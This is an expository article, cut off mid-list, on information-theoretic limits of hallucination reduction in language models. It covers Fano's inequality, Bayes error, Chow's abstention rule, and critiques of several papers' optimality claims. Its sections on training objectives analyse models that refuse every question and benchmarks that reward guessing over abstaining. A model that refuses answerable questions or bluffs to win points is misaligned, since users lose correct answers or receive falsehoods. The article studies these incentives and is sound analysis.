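# Information-theoretic limits on reducing hallucination in language models: optimality claims and the lower bounds they need

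## What it means to reach an information-theoretic limit

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. To make hallucinations rarer, developers let a model search documents before it answers, compare several of its answers, or train it to say "I don't know". Occasionally someone calls a method, or the models themselves, optimal, meaning that error has fallen as far as the available information allows.

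*Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Chlon, 2025) includes a theorem stating that transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, "achieve information-theoretic optimality when averaged over permutations", meaning over the possible orders of the evidence in the prompt. The paper also derives a rule for when a model should answer and when it should decline. In a test of the rule, it reports almost no hallucinations, with the system declining 24% of the questions. Establishing optimality requires a proof, because the claim covers every system that could be built from the same evidence and these results measure only one.

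### Counting false answers

The hallucination rate is the share of a system's answers that are false. Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", and coverage is the share of queries that the system does answer. (When a model generates text without any question, there are no answers to count, and the hallucination rate is then the probability that the model gives to false statements.)

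The measured gap between two models' hallucination rates can depend heavily on whether wrong answers are divided by all questions or only by the questions answered. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of work by Kalai and colleagues, reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. OpenAI's "error rate" divides wrong answers by all questions, so o4-mini's rate is almost three times as high. As a share of the questions answered, the hallucination rates are 54% (26 out of 48) and 76% (75 out of 99), a much smaller difference.

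A model can also give fewer false answers simply by answering less often. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple remedy on four frontier models from late 2025, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they do not. Every model made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers.

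### Measuring information

The entropy of an unknown quantity X is its average uncertainty, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measured in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy. A stranger's birthday has log₂ 365, or about 8.51 bits, if leap years are ignored and all dates are equally likely. Much of the theory of hallucination uses natural logarithms instead, which give entropy in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

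Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is how much knowing Y lowers the entropy of X on average. Error rates do not fall in simple proportion to the bits gained. For example, knowing the month of someone's birthday lowers the uncertainty about the date from 8.51 bits to 4.93, so the month carries 3.58 bits, over 40% of the original uncertainty. The best guess from the month alone is still wrong about 97% of the time, because about thirty days remain possible.

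KL divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)), measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, D(P‖Q) is 0.74 bits. Swapping the coins gives 0.53 bits, so KL divergence is not symmetric, as an ordinary distance would be. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains that mutual information is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of X and Y from the one they would have if they were independent.

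### Shannon's theorem as the model case

Claude Shannon's 1948 channel coding theorem is the standard example of a true optimality result. A channel carries symbols from a sender to a receiver and corrupts some of them at random. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input statistics allows. A channel that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and flips 1% of them at random has a capacity of 919 bits a second. This is less than the 990 digits that arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know which digits were flipped. The entropy of "flipped or not" at 1% is 0.081 bits per digit, which reduces the capacity by 81 bits a second. A channel that flips half of all digits has zero capacity, even though the other half arrive correctly, because the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

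Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem establishes that codes with arbitrarily small error probability exist at every rate below capacity but at no rate above it, regardless of the codes' length or design.

The impossibility half is a lower bound, also called a converse, which is a proof that no scheme in a stated class has an error below a given value. The other half is achievability, a proof that some scheme reaches a given error. Achievability proofs usually construct the scheme, but Shannon instead averaged the error over a large family of codes and showed that the average is small, so at least one code in the family must be good. Practical codes came much later. Low-density parity-check codes with very long blocks now get within 0.0045 decibels of the limit on one standard model of noise, a gap we can measure only because the converse establishes the limit.

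In a cruder scheme, the sender transmits every digit three times and the receiver takes the majority. On the channel with 1% flips, this cuts the error from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, and more repetitions cut it further. The scheme provably works, but it is far from optimal because other codes reach smaller errors at well over twice its speed.

The optimality gap is the difference between a scheme's error and the lowest error possible on the same problem. The lowest error is usually not known exactly, so the gap has to be bounded using an upper limit on the scheme's error and a lower limit on the error of any scheme. If a method has a proven error of at most 8% and the problem has a proven lower bound of 5%, the gap is at most 3 percentage points. If the best proven lower bound is 0.1%, the same method could be optimal or almost 8 points from the optimum. Scarlett and Cevher describe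 converse bounds as "certificates for near-optimality", and a tighter bound gives a stronger certificate. Their guide covers Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum probability of error when mutual information is limited.

The phrase "on the same problem" also restricts the claim. If the receiver gets a second, independent copy of the transmission, the limit is no longer 919 bits. Allowing a language model to search the web, compare ten of its own answers, or decline to answer similarly changes the problem, and a lower bound for one version of the problem need not hold for the others.

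### Four statements that sound alike

Discussions of the limits of hallucination tend to run together four different statements:

1. Hallucination can never be wholly eliminated.
2. The hallucination rate is at least some number.
3. This method guarantees a rate of at most some number.
4. This method is within some distance of the best possible.

Only the last is a claim of optimality.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) proves that hallucination cannot be completely eliminated. The proof uses diagonalization, the method Cantor used to show that no list contains all the real numbers. It pairs each model in a list with a different input, then defines a world in which the correct output for each input differs from what the paired model produces. Every model on the list is therefore wrong somewhere in that world. Further theorems extend the result to infinitely many inputs per model and to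 every computable model. None of these theorems establishes how often errors occur. The errors could all be on inputs that nobody will ever type, and *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies along these lines.

OpenAI denies that hallucination is inevitable, arguing that a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". The apparent conflict with the diagonal construction comes mostly from different definitions of error. In that construction, every input has a required output, so a refusal counts as an error.

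*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a numerical lower bound on the hallucination rate for arbitrary facts, which no rule could predict, such as who had what for lunch. For a calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities roughly match frequencies in the world, the hallucination rate on such facts is at least close to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If half of the lunch reports in the data appear once, about half of the lunch reports that the model generates should be false. Kalai and Vempala caution that this does not make hallucination inevitable, since later stages of training can lower the rate while making the model less calibrated. The bound limits calibrated models as a class and does not measure how well a particular method performs.

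*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) gives a guarantee for a particular method. It covers tasks with a fixed input and a definite criterion of correctness. The method runs the same prompt several times in separate contexts and uses a language model to judge which output is right. If each run fails independently 20% of the time, all five of five runs fail about 3 times in 10,000. The failure rate of the whole pipeline, including the judge, also falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on the judge's reliability. The guarantee holds under its assumptions, but, as with sending every digit three times, it doesn't show whether another procedure could do as well with fewer repetitions, such as two runs. Once a method can push its error towards zero, the gap that matters is between the number of queries it uses and the fewest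 that any method would need for the same error rate.

Showing how close a method is to the best possible requires a lower bound and a performance guarantee for the same problem. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 a lower bound that covers every learning algorithm, then gave an efficient algorithm that comes close to it. With 365 possible answers per question, 100 million training examples, and 20% of examples containing a question that appears only once, their formulas give an error of at least 18.0% for calibrated models and at most 20.1% for the algorithm, each with 99% probability. The algorithm is therefore within about two percentage points of the optimum among calibrated models, although it may still be wrong about 20% of the time.

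### Why an error floor needs a coverage

A method can reach an information-theoretic limit on error and still be useless. Suppose a system must name a stranger's birthday with no data about the person, and all 365 dates are equally likely. If its rule picks date d with probability q(d), its chance of being right is Σ q(d)/365. The q(d) add up to 1, so this chance is 1/365 for every rule, and the error rate is always 364/365, or about 99.7%. This error rate is a lower bound, and every rule attains it with an optimality gap of zero, including the rule of answering "September 10" for everybody.

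If the system says "I don't know" to every question, it is never wrong, even though it still has no information about the answers. The 99.7% limit therefore applies only at full coverage, when the system must answer every question.

Real workloads mix both kinds of question. Suppose a system has reliably stored the birthdays for half of its queries and has no information about the rest. At 50% coverage, it can avoid false answers entirely. At 75% coverage, at least 33% of its answers are false, and at full coverage, at least 49.9% are. Each figure is an exact limit, but it is not very informative without the coverage it applies to. Similarly, near-zero hallucination with 24% abstention could be excellent or mediocre, depending on the hallucination rate that the best possible rule would achieve at 76% coverage with the same evidence.

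### Three ways to lack an answer

A model cannot know a stranger's birthday because its training data never included it. A model can also lack a fact that the data did include, because training did not store that fact in its weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) study a world of random facts in which training includes every true statement. They prove that if the model retains only a bounded amount of information per fact, and true statements are rare among the plausible ones, it cannot recognise a fixed share of the truths without also accepting some fixed share of the falsehoods. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) had already traced false positives to limited memory in a similar setting.

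A model can also answer incorrectly when the prompt contains all the information it needs but its computation does not use it. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The question contains the word, so the entropy of the right answer given the prompt is zero bits, and a lower bound on error derived from missing information is also zero. Reducing the error therefore requires better computation. One obstacle is that the model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letter by letter. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and reliably counts one D.

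## Error floors from incomplete evidence about the answer

A system that must name someone's birthday from partial evidence does best by picking the date that the evidence makes most probable. The error rate of this rule is the Bayes error, the lowest that any rule can achieve when it must answer from the same evidence. It equals one minus the probability of the most likely answer, averaged over the evidence that the system might receive. Because the system must always answer, coverage is 100% and the error rate is also the hallucination rate.

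Computing the exact Bayes error requires the joint probabilities of every answer and every piece of evidence, which nobody has for real language model queries. Fano's inequality bounds this error from below using a single number, the conditional entropy of the answer given the evidence.

### From uncertainty to error

Write X for the right answer, Y for the evidence and M for the number of possible answers. A rule guesses X from Y and is wrong with probability e. Let E equal 1 when the guess is wrong and 0 when it is right. By the chain rule for entropy, the uncertainty about two quantities together is the uncertainty about one of them plus whatever uncertainty about the other then remains. Taking X and E in both orders gives

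H(X|Y) + H(E|X,Y) = H(E|Y) + H(X|E,Y).

- H(E|X,Y) is zero, because Y fixes the guess and comparing the guess with X settles whether it is wrong.
- H(E|Y) is at most h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e), the entropy of an event with probability e, because evidence cannot raise the average uncertainty.
- H(X|E,Y) is at most e log₂(M−1), because a right guess leaves no uncertainty and a wrong one leaves at most M−1 candidates.

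Substituting these gives Fano's inequality:

H(X|Y) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M−1).

If the evidence leaves a lot of uncertainty, H(X|Y) on the left is large, and e has to be large enough for the right-hand side to match it. Randomized rules do no better, since their error is an average over deterministic rules. When all M answers are equally likely beforehand, H(X|Y) is log₂ M − I(X;Y). For this case, Scarlett and Cevher give a looser bound that is easier to calculate, which in bits is e ≥ 1 − (I(X;Y) + 1)/log₂ M.

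The bound still holds if the evidence is processed further. Let Z be anything computed from Y, such as a summary or a chain of reasoning. The data-processing inequality states that I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The proof again expands one quantity in two orders, this time the information that Y and Z together carry about X. The first expansion is I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y), where the second term is zero because Z depends on X only through Y. The other is I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), where the second term cannot be negative. Equating the two gives the inequality.

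For a language model, the Y in "only through Y" has to include both the weights and the prompt, because the model draws on both. A floor computed from the prompt alone does not apply to a model whose weights contain the birthday. Ten answers to the same question draw on the same weights and prompt, plus some random numbers, so together they cannot contain more about the birthday than the weights and prompt do. They may well contain more than a single answer does.

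### Six bits, three different floors

In the earlier example, the 365 equally likely dates have 8.51 bits of entropy. If the evidence carries 6 bits about the date, 2.51 bits of uncertainty remain, and the forced error depends on how that uncertainty is spread.

Suppose the evidence narrows the date to one of 64 groups of five or six equally likely dates. The best guess is right with probability 64/365, or 17.5%, so the error rate is at least about 82%. Abstaining hardly helps, because a system that answered only when the group had five dates would still get 80% of its answers wrong.

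Now suppose a record gives the exact date 70.5% of the time and is otherwise blank. It also carries about 6 bits, since 0.705 × 8.51 ≈ 6. If the system must always answer, it is right when the record has a date and almost always wrong when it doesn't, so the forced error is about 29%. But because the system can detect a blank record, it can decline in those cases and give no false answers at 70.5% coverage.

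A noisy record always shows a date, which is correct about 79% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be any of the other 364 dates. This too leaves 2.51 bits of uncertainty, because h(0.208) + 0.208 × log₂ 364 = 2.51. Trusting the record gives an error of about 21%, exactly the Fano floor (the looser version gives 18%). Abstaining does not lower the error rate among answered queries, because every record looks equally reliable and declining some queries removes right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

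The Bayes error also has a simple upper bound. If H bits of uncertainty remain about a date, the most likely date has a probability of at least 2^(−H). Here 2.51 bits remain, so the best guess is right at least 2^(−2.51), or 17.5%, of the time. Six bits of information therefore put the Bayes error anywhere between 21% and about 82%, with the noisy record at the low end and the grouped dates at the high end. Mutual information alone is not enough to tell whether a system with a 29% error is already optimal.

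### When Fano's floor is the true one

The gap between the Fano floor and the truth has an exact form, which Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, derive by keeping the terms of the proof instead of bounding them. For equally likely answers,

I(X;Y) = [log₂ M − h(e) − e log₂(M−1)] + [h(e) − H(E|Y)] + e [log₂(M−1) − H(X|Y, E=1)].

The first bracket is the smallest number of bits compatible with error e. The other two terms are slack, and neither can be negative. The middle one vanishes if the guess is equally reliable whatever the evidence turns out to be. The last one vanishes if a wrong guess leaves all the other answers equally likely. Karim and colleagues apply the formula to a model's output, but it holds for evidence too:

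| Evidence carrying 6 bits | Forced error | Fewest bits for that error | Slack from uneven reliability | Slack from uneven confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date narrowed to about 5.7 candidates | 82% | 0.83 | 0 | 5.17 |
| Exact date 70.5% of the time, otherwise blank | 29% | 5.13 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Noisy record | 21% | 6.00 | 0 | 0 |

Real questions probably rarely resemble the noisy record. Someone who misremembers a capital city usually wavers between two or three cities in the right country, so the confusion is very uneven and the true error floor is well above the one given by Fano's inequality. Reliability is also often uneven, which is why abstaining is worthwhile.

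### Evidence that a model has and does not use

A model's error can be close to 100% even when the floor is zero. Karim and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of Chlon and colleagues, built two tasks to study this. In one, the prompt assigns the word "apple" to KEY1, continues with filler text, assigns "banana" to KEY2, adds more filler and asks for KEY1. In the other, the prompt gives the same key three values in turn and asks for the first. The prompt fixes the answer in both tasks, so the Bayes error is zero. There are about 50 candidate words, so a random guess would be correct about 2% of the time.

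With 256 tokens of filler, Gemma-2-2B answered the two-key task correctly 99.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B was correct 10.7% of the time in one run and 20.0% in another with the same nominal settings. About 65% of its errors were wrong words from the candidate list, and the rest were not on the list.

Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to test whether the right word was still present inside the model. They used only trials on which Qwen had chosen the wrong candidate. The probe recovered the right word 74% of the time from the final layer and 8% from a middle layer. Because the probe is a rule for guessing the answer from the internal state, its result means the Bayes error of the final-layer state is at most about 26% on these trials, where the model's own error was 100%. With 512 tokens of filler, the model got nothing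 right and the final-layer probe recovered 39%, so some information also became harder to read as the distance grew.

The paper also tries to express the waste in nats. It defines available information as the mutual information between the right answer and the internal state, used information as the mutual information between the right answer and the output, and "routing efficiency" as the ratio of used to available information. By Fano's inequality, the output's 25.5% accuracy implies at least 0.45 nats of used information. The same formula gives 2.32 nats for the probe, which Karim and colleagues offer only as a proxy. Both numbers are lower bounds, so the low figure for the output does not show that little information was used. The grouped dates have an 82% error with 6 bits of information, which contradicts the paper's remark that high error implies low used information. The probe's accuracy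 on wrong answers is much better evidence of waste.

Restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score on the two-key task from 0 to 399 correct out of 400 at a filler length of 1,024 tokens. The reminders add no information about an answer that the prompt already fixes, so the gain comes entirely from better use of the prompt. But the experimenters chose which line to repeat, and in the three-value task this comes close to solving the problem for the model. They describe control conditions with sham and wrong reminders but report results only for correct ones. The reminders also failed in one case, raising a Llama model's accuracy on the three-value task at 2,048 tokens only from 0% to 0.3%. Most of these experiments used models with two or three billion parameters on artificial tasks, so they show that the failure exists but provide little evidence of how much hallucination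 it causes in large systems.

### A predicted collapse in single-pass reasoning

Multi-hop question answering involves questions that require several facts in sequence, such as "what is the birth date of the lead actor in the film directed by the person who wrote *Dune*?" *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit on how well a model can answer such questions in one pass over a supplied text.

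They assume that the model uses only the supplied text. The "demand" of a question is the entropy of its answer given the question and the text, and the "capacity" of the model is the entropy of its output. An output cannot carry more information than its own entropy, so Fano's inequality gives, for accuracy a,

demand − capacity ≤ h(a) + (1−a) log₂(M−1).

If the text leaves all the candidates about equally likely, this simplifies to a ≤ (capacity + 1)/demand. With a capacity of 200 bits, the ceiling on accuracy stays at 100% up to a demand of 201 bits, then falls to 91% at 221 bits (a 10% overload) and 50% at 402 bits. Wan and colleagues call this an "accuracy cliff", although the decline is gradual.

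The algebra is correct, but the bound does not limit the tasks it is meant for. In the benchmark that Wan and colleagues built, the text determines every answer, so the demand as they define it is zero and the inequality permits perfect accuracy at any capacity. If the text did leave the answer open, a larger capacity would not lower the error floor, because the model computes its output from the question and the text, and by the data-processing inequality that output cannot contain more information about the answer than they do.

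For the tests, Wan and colleagues replaced the entropy with a formula in which demand grows in proportion to text length and is multiplied by a constant factor for each extra hop. The benchmark has 7,200 questions about fictitious people and companies, with one to four hops and texts of 500 to 10,000 tokens that contain many similar-looking distractors. For each prompting method, they fitted four parameters, including the capacity, to 24 average scores. On Qwen3-14B, the fitted curves differ from the scores by 3 to 10 percentage points on average.

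A good fit of this kind does not confirm an upper bound, because the procedure penalises scores above and below the curve equally and the "ceiling" can run through the middle of the data. For chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning, the fitted ceiling for four hops and 4,000 tokens is about 0.37, but the model scored 0.49. The units are also arbitrary, since multiplying both the demand and (capacity + 1) by the same number changes no prediction, so a capacity in bits cannot be determined from the scores. The fitted demand for the hardest questions is almost 900 bits, whereas picking one name out of a 10,000-token text takes about 13 bits.

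On four-hop questions, chain-of-thought prompting scored 0.98 with 500 tokens of text but only 0.09 with 10,000. This decline reflects how well these models compute, so a lower bound that explains it would have to limit computation.

Several passes help with that. Wan and colleagues' system, InfoQA, prompts for only the first link, writes the result into the question, discards its earlier reasoning and repeats. On questions with two to four hops, it scored 0.86 on average, while the best other method, a majority vote over five answers, scored 0.75. When InfoQA did not split questions into single steps, its score fell to 0.65. Every pass reads the same text, so InfoQA has no more evidence than the other methods and the floor stays at zero. InfoQA gets closer to that floor but adds a new risk, because four steps that each succeed 95% of the time all succeed only 81% of the time.

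### What reasoning can add

Reasoning can produce answers that a model would otherwise miss, but by Shannon's measures it adds no information, because evidence already contains everything that follows from it, however hard the derivation. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) offers a formal account that accommodates both this view and the view that reasoning adds information.

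In this account, knowledge is a set of items, and reasoning is an operation that adds relevant conclusions to the set, with a budget that limits each step. Repeating the operation until nothing new appears gives the closure of the set, which is everything the reasoner can derive from it. A separate score measures how much of the uncertainty about a query a set can resolve within the budget. With a finite budget, the score can rise as reasoning proceeds, from 3 bits to 5 in one toy example. With an unlimited budget, it is 5 from the start and reasoning doesn't change it. Similarly, a matrix completely determines its eigenvalues, but someone still has to calculate them.

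The theorem that unlimited reasoning reveals information without creating any assumes that two sets with the same closure have the same score. A set and its closure have the same closure, so the conclusion follows immediately, and anyone who doubts it can equally doubt the assumption. The account also assumes that new premises never overturn old conclusions. For Shannon information, the data-processing inequality gives the result without either assumption. Karpowicz adds a reasoning budget, which makes it possible to describe a model that is unsure of something its evidence settles, such as the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK.

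By contrast, a model cannot always infer facts about the world from the information it has. In Karpowicz's example, a model has stored that two countries were negotiating and that one of them wanted a trade agreement. It can infer what the talks were probably about. But if nothing in its weights or prompt depends on how the talks ended, it cannot work out the outcome by reasoning, and a confident answer would be a guess.

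The impossibility in the paper's title comes from a different theorem. Karpowicz models the components of a language model, such as its attention heads, as bidders in an auwho hold private knowledge and pay or receive transfers for their influence on the answer. An ideal mechanism would have four properties: each bidder does best by reporting truthfully whatever the others report, the transfers sum to zero (Karpowicz's formal version of not creating information from nothing), every bidder with relevant knowledge gains by taking part, and the answer is the best that the knowledge allows. According to the theorem, no mechanism has all four when the bidders contest a relevant fact that they all hold.

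The proof uses a known result from auction theory that truthfulness and the best answer together force the transfers into a particular form. With two bidders, the simplest case, these transfers can sum to zero only if the value of the answer splits into two parts, each of which ignores one bidder's report. If it does split, the value with both reports, minus the two values with one report, plus the value with none, equals zero. When both bidders hold the same fact, worth 1, the answer is worth 1 if at least one reports it and 0 otherwise. The sum is then 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the transfers cannot sum to zero. With two different facts, each worth 1, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and they can.

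Karpowicz acknowledges the theorem's limits. Its proof never uses the participation property. The conflict disappears if honesty has to be advantageous only on average, or if some available response expresses the whole relevant truth. The paper has no experiments, and the theorem does not imply that any answer is false. A related theorem about transformers gives an imbalance of 5.56 for a toy model that correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox". Merging two components on paper changes that figure but not the output. Neither theorem gives a minimum hallucination rate, so neither can serve as the lower bound in an optimality proof.

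### Retrieval lowers the floor

A retrieved document can lower the error floor, which reasoning alone cannot do, because it can supply information about the answer that is in neither the model's weights nor its prompt. If D is the document, the total information about the answer is I(X;Y) + I(X;D|Y), and the second term is what retrieval contributes. With the grouped dates, a reliable document that states the birthday supplies the missing 2.51 bits and lowers the floor from 82% to zero. An error rate below 82% after such a search does not contradict the original floor, which applies only without the document. A document that only repeats the prompt contributes nothing, and Karim and colleagues point out that retrieval is not enough when the model fails to use evidence already in its context.

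Extra evidence cannot raise the Bayes error, because the best rule can ignore it, but it can easily raise an actual model's error. In Wan and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen3-14B, prompted without written reasoning, scored 1.00 on one-hop questions with a 500-token context and 0.91 when irrelevant text lengthened the context to 10,000 tokens.

Documents can also be wrong. An answer has support if it follows from the authorised evidence, and Karpowicz proves that support and truth are logically independent. For example, a model may correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital when its documents cover only the country's population and largest cities, so the answer has no support. If a document claims that water boils at 100 °C at every altitude, a model that repeats the claim gives a supported but false answer. Checking answers against their sources therefore catches departures from the sources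 but not errors in the sources themselves.

More information does not always reduce the forced error, either. Suppose retrieval adds a second noisy record of the birthday, independent of the first and also correct 79% of the time. When the two disagree, the system has no reason to prefer one, so the forced error stays at exactly 21%. A third such record reduces it to about 8%. Two records are still very useful if the system may decline to answer. If it answers only when they agree, it answers about 63% of the queries, and about 0.02% of those answers are wrong.

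## How permission to abstain changes the limit

When a system may decline to answer, the limit becomes a curve that shows the lowest hallucination rate any rule can reach with the available evidence at each level of coverage, the share of questions answered. For example, with two noisy records of a birthday, the lowest possible error rate is 21% at full coverage and close to zero at 63% coverage.

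### Chow's rule

The rule that reaches this curve is to answer when the probability of being right is at least a threshold t, and otherwise to decline. C. K. Chow analysed it in 1970 for pattern recognition. It is optimal when a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs t/(1−t) points and declining earns nothing. If the best guess is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) = (p − t)/(1−t).

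This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, so no other rule can have a higher expected score.

The rule also has the lowest hallucination rate of any rule with the same coverage. A rule that answered as many queries with fewer wrong answers would have more right answers and so a higher score, but the calculation shows that no rule scores higher. Raising t moves the system along the curve from full coverage towards zero.

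*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves a general version of this result. The same kind of threshold rule is optimal whether a developer sets a penalty for declining, caps the error rate and maximises coverage, or fixes a minimum coverage and minimises the error rate. If many queries fall exactly at the threshold, the rule answers a random share of them.

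Suppose a system receives 1,000 queries. Its best guess is right with probability 0.99 on 500 of them, 0.8 on 300 and 0.3 on 200, and it can tell these groups apart. If it answers everything, it will give 5 + 60 + 140 = 205 wrong answers on average, an error rate of 20.5%. Declining the 200 hardest queries reduces this average to 65 wrong answers out of 800, or 8.1%. Answering only the 500 easiest reduces the error rate to 1%.

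A 5% cap on the error rate applies to the average, so the system can answer some queries on which it is less than 95% sure. Answering only when it is at least 95% sure would give 50% coverage. Because the error rate on the easiest queries is well below 5%, the system can also answer 133 of the queries on which it is 80% sure. This raises coverage to 63%, the optimum for that cap, but a user who gets one of those extra answers faces a 20% risk of a falsehood.

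### Why one point says nothing about optimality

Three workloads can have the same error rate at full coverage and very different curves:

| Workload of 1,000 queries | Lowest error at 100% coverage | At 80% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: the three groups above | 20.5% | 8.1% | 1% |
| Clear-cut: 795 certain answers, 205 hopeless queries | 20.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Uniform: every guess right with probability 0.795 | 20.5% | 20.5% | 20.5% |

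An 8.1% error rate at 80% coverage is optimal on the mixed workload, 7.5 points above the lower limit on the clear-cut workload, and impossible on the uniform workload. At the 76% coverage that Chlon and colleagues report, the lower limits would be 7.5%, zero and 20.5%, respectively.

A system can have a lower hallucination rate than another and still have a larger optimality gap. On the mixed workload, a system that answers half the queries with a 5% error rate is 4 percentage points above the limit for that coverage, while one that answers 80% of them with an 8.1% error rate is exactly at the limit for 80% coverage.

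Plotting the true curve requires knowing how p varies over queries, which is even harder than finding the Bayes error. Entropy gives some information about the curve. For questions with two possible answers, *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) proves that under Chow's rule the share of all queries that receive a wrong answer is at most (1−t)/h(t) times the conditional entropy in bits. If the conditional entropy is 0.3 bits, this share is at most 15% when the system must always answer and at most 6.4% with a threshold of 0.9. These are upper bounds on the best rule's error, so they cannot supply the lower bound that an optimality claim needs.

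### When the confidence score is wrong

Chow's rule uses the true probability of being right given the evidence, but a language model has only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. For example, a model might be right on 60% of the medical questions where it reports 90% confidence, and on 80% of the geography questions where it reports 80% confidence. A single threshold of 85% would then accept the medical answers and reject the more accurate geography answers.

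Errors in a score are easier to repair if they leave the ranking intact. Franc and colleagues show that a score reaches the curve if it ranks queries in order of their true risk. If a model reports 70% whenever it should report 90%, and all its other estimates shift in the same way, a developer can lower the threshold to compensate. But if a score cannot distinguish the 300 medium queries in the mixed workload from the 200 hard ones, a system at 80% coverage has to pick 300 of those 500 at random, and its error rate rises from 8.1% to 15.6%.

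The 15.6% figure is optimal among rules that use only the score, but it is 7.5 points from the limit for rules that use the full evidence, which, unlike the score, separates the groups.

### Objectives that ignore half of the trade

If training minimises hallucination and nothing else, the best policy is to refuse every question. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this as a proposition about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. An imperfect model risks hallucinating whenever it attempts an answer, so the objective favours refusing even questions the model would almost certainly get right. The proposition also states that maximising correct answers alone pushes refusals of answerable questions to zero, because only an attempt can earn credit.

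Gui and colleagues also state in their theorem that rewarding only reasoning that uses exactly the required evidence keeps refusals at a stable level. The proof of this part is weaker. Declining an answerable question earns nothing under this objective too, so even a small chance of a faithful answer makes an attempt worthwhile.

Their training method also uses a different reward, based on the original model's share of correct responses, x₀, and of hallucinations, y₀. The reward is y₀ for a correct response, −x₀ for a hallucination and 0 for wrongly declining. On an answerable question, attempting an answer therefore has a higher expected reward than declining when p exceeds x₀/(x₀+y₀), which is Chow's rule with a threshold set by the original model. If that model was correct 60% of the time and hallucinated 30% of the time, the threshold is 67%.

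The full system reduced hallucinations by 4.7 percentage points on average and raised correctness by 1.6 points on three multi-hop benchmarks, compared with earlier reinforcement-learning methods. Declining to answer counts as correct when the supplied documents lack the answer, so a better-placed threshold for declining could explain part of both gains.

Ordinary benchmarks mostly reward never abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that when a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", though under its rubric, that response may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

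Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn points whenever the search fails. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that makes a model abstain when two answers disagree. Every model gave fewer correct answers with the safeguard, so a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank each model lower with it than without it.

Their 2025 preprint proposes that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 (the preprint misprints this as 2) and 9 at 0.9. Some exams have long used penalties of this kind, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. On the mixed workload, the penalty determines which policy wins:

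| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score at 100% coverage | At 80% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **795** | 735 | 495 |
| 1 | 590 | **670** | 490 |
| 9 | −1,050 | 150 | **450** |

All three policies are on the optimal curve, so a benchmark that hides its penalty would reward a model partly for guessing that penalty. If the instructions state the threshold, a single model can adjust its coverage to each penalty and do best under all of them. Kalai and colleagues call this "behavioral calibration". An evaluator can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical probability.

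### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods choose a threshold from data and give a guarantee even if the model's confidence scores are badly calibrated. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes a version for abstention that works as follows:

1. The developer collects a calibration set of questions with known answers, drawn independently from the same source as future queries. The model answers each one, and the developer records its confidence score and whether it was right.
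2. For each candidate threshold, the developer takes the answers that score above it, computes their error rate and adds a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). Here m is the number of such answers and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.
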